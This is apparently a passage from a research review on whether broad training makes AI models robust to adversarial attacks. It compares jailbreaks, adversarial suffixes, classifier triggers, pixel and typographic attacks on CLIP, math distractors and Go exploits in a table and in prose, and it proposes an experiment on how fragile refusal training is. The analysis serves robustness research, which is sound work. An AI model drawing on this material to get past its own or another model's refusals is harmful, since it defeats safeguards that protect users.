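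The attacks on strong reasoning models also had small effects. CatAttack's sentences caused few extra errors, if any, and specially written false hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash by only a few points. These results are consistent with the breadth hypothesis, but these models also differ from weaker ones in size, reasoning and post-training, and any of these differences could explain the results.

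They may also look robust because nobody has attacked them very hard. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, including members of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme and experts at British and US government institutes. By contrast, the model that wrote the false hints was never given GPT-5.1's or Gemini's responses to them.

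This difference in effort is the best argument for still considering jailbreaks. They show what determined people can do to the most broadly trained models, and no comparable record exists for capability attacks. If skilled attackers spent months trying to make a leading model fail at simple arithmetic, and were paid for each success, a low success rate would be much better evidence of robustness than anything available now.

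Nikolić and colleagues' design could be adapted to compare jailbreaks with attacks on capability. Researchers could train a copy of a model to refuse a set of mathematics problems. One attacker would try to make the copy answer the problems, and another, with the same number of queries, would try to make the original model answer them wrongly. If the first attack were much easier, refusal would be more fragile than the skill, and jailbreak success rates would be a bad guide to how easily the skill fails.

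### Comparing the attacks

The table shows whether each kind of attack meets the conditions for a direct test. A narrow control is a comparable model that was trained more narrowly and faced the same attack.

| Attack | Did broad training teach the behaviour? | Is the right answer fixed? | Did the attack adapt to the target? | Is there a narrow control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go exploits | No, KataGo learned from its own games | Yes, the rules decide who wins | Yes | KataGo is the narrow model, but there is no broad one to compare |
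| Triggers on text classifiers | Partly, but narrow fine-tuning followed | Often not | Usually | No close match |
| Suffixes on general language models | Mostly, though later training shaped the form of the answers | Usually | Yes | No |
| Pixel changes against CLIP | Yes | Yes, if the changes are small | Yes | Yes, ImageNet classifiers of similar design |
| Misleading written words against CLIP | Yes | Yes | No, the words were chosen in advance | Yes, for words printed on pictures |
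| Distractors in mathematics | Partly, with much later training in reasoning | Usually, but some hints blur the question | Partly, mostly on a weaker model | No |
| Jailbreaks | Mostly not, since refusal comes from later training | The model should refuse, but judging its answers can be hard | Often, with great effort | No |

**Pixel changes against CLIP come closest to testing the breadth hypothesis directly.** They refute the strong version, that broad training removes adversarial failures. They also give some evidence about the comparative version, that broad models are harder to attack than narrow ones, because researchers have attacked ImageNet classifiers in the same way. CLIP failed under smaller changes than those classifiers did, but the two kinds of model differed too much for this to refute the comparative version.

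The suffixes that Liu and colleagues built against Jev can also test the strong version of the claim, but they can't test the comparative version, because nobody has run the same search against a narrow classifier. The suffixes built on smaller general models are less useful even for the strong version, because some of those models may only have switched from always guessing one answer to always guessing another.

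Triggers on fine-tuned classifiers mainly test whether pretraining protects a model from unreliable shortcuts it learns during fine-tuning. Pretraining did not provide that protection on SNLI. This result matters to anyone who builds a classifier on a pretrained model, but it is weak evidence about how the model would have behaved without fine-tuning.

Attacks that use written words or mathematical distractors are better tests of the limited version of the claim, that broad training removes only blind spots for unfamiliar situations, because people can carry them out by hand. The written-word attacks are evidence against this version for CLIP. The distractors could be evidence against it for reasoning models, but their measured effects on the strongest ones are too small and too poorly controlled to settle the question.

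The Go exploits can't test any version of the hypothesis, because no broadly trained Go program has faced them.

Jailbreaks refute the strong version of the claim only if that version covers everything a finished chatbot does, including refusing. They don't refute the limited version, even though people write many of them by hand and some use unusual kinds of input. Those inputs are unusual only relative to the safety training. A jailbreak works only if the model can interpret the input, which it learned to do from its broad data.
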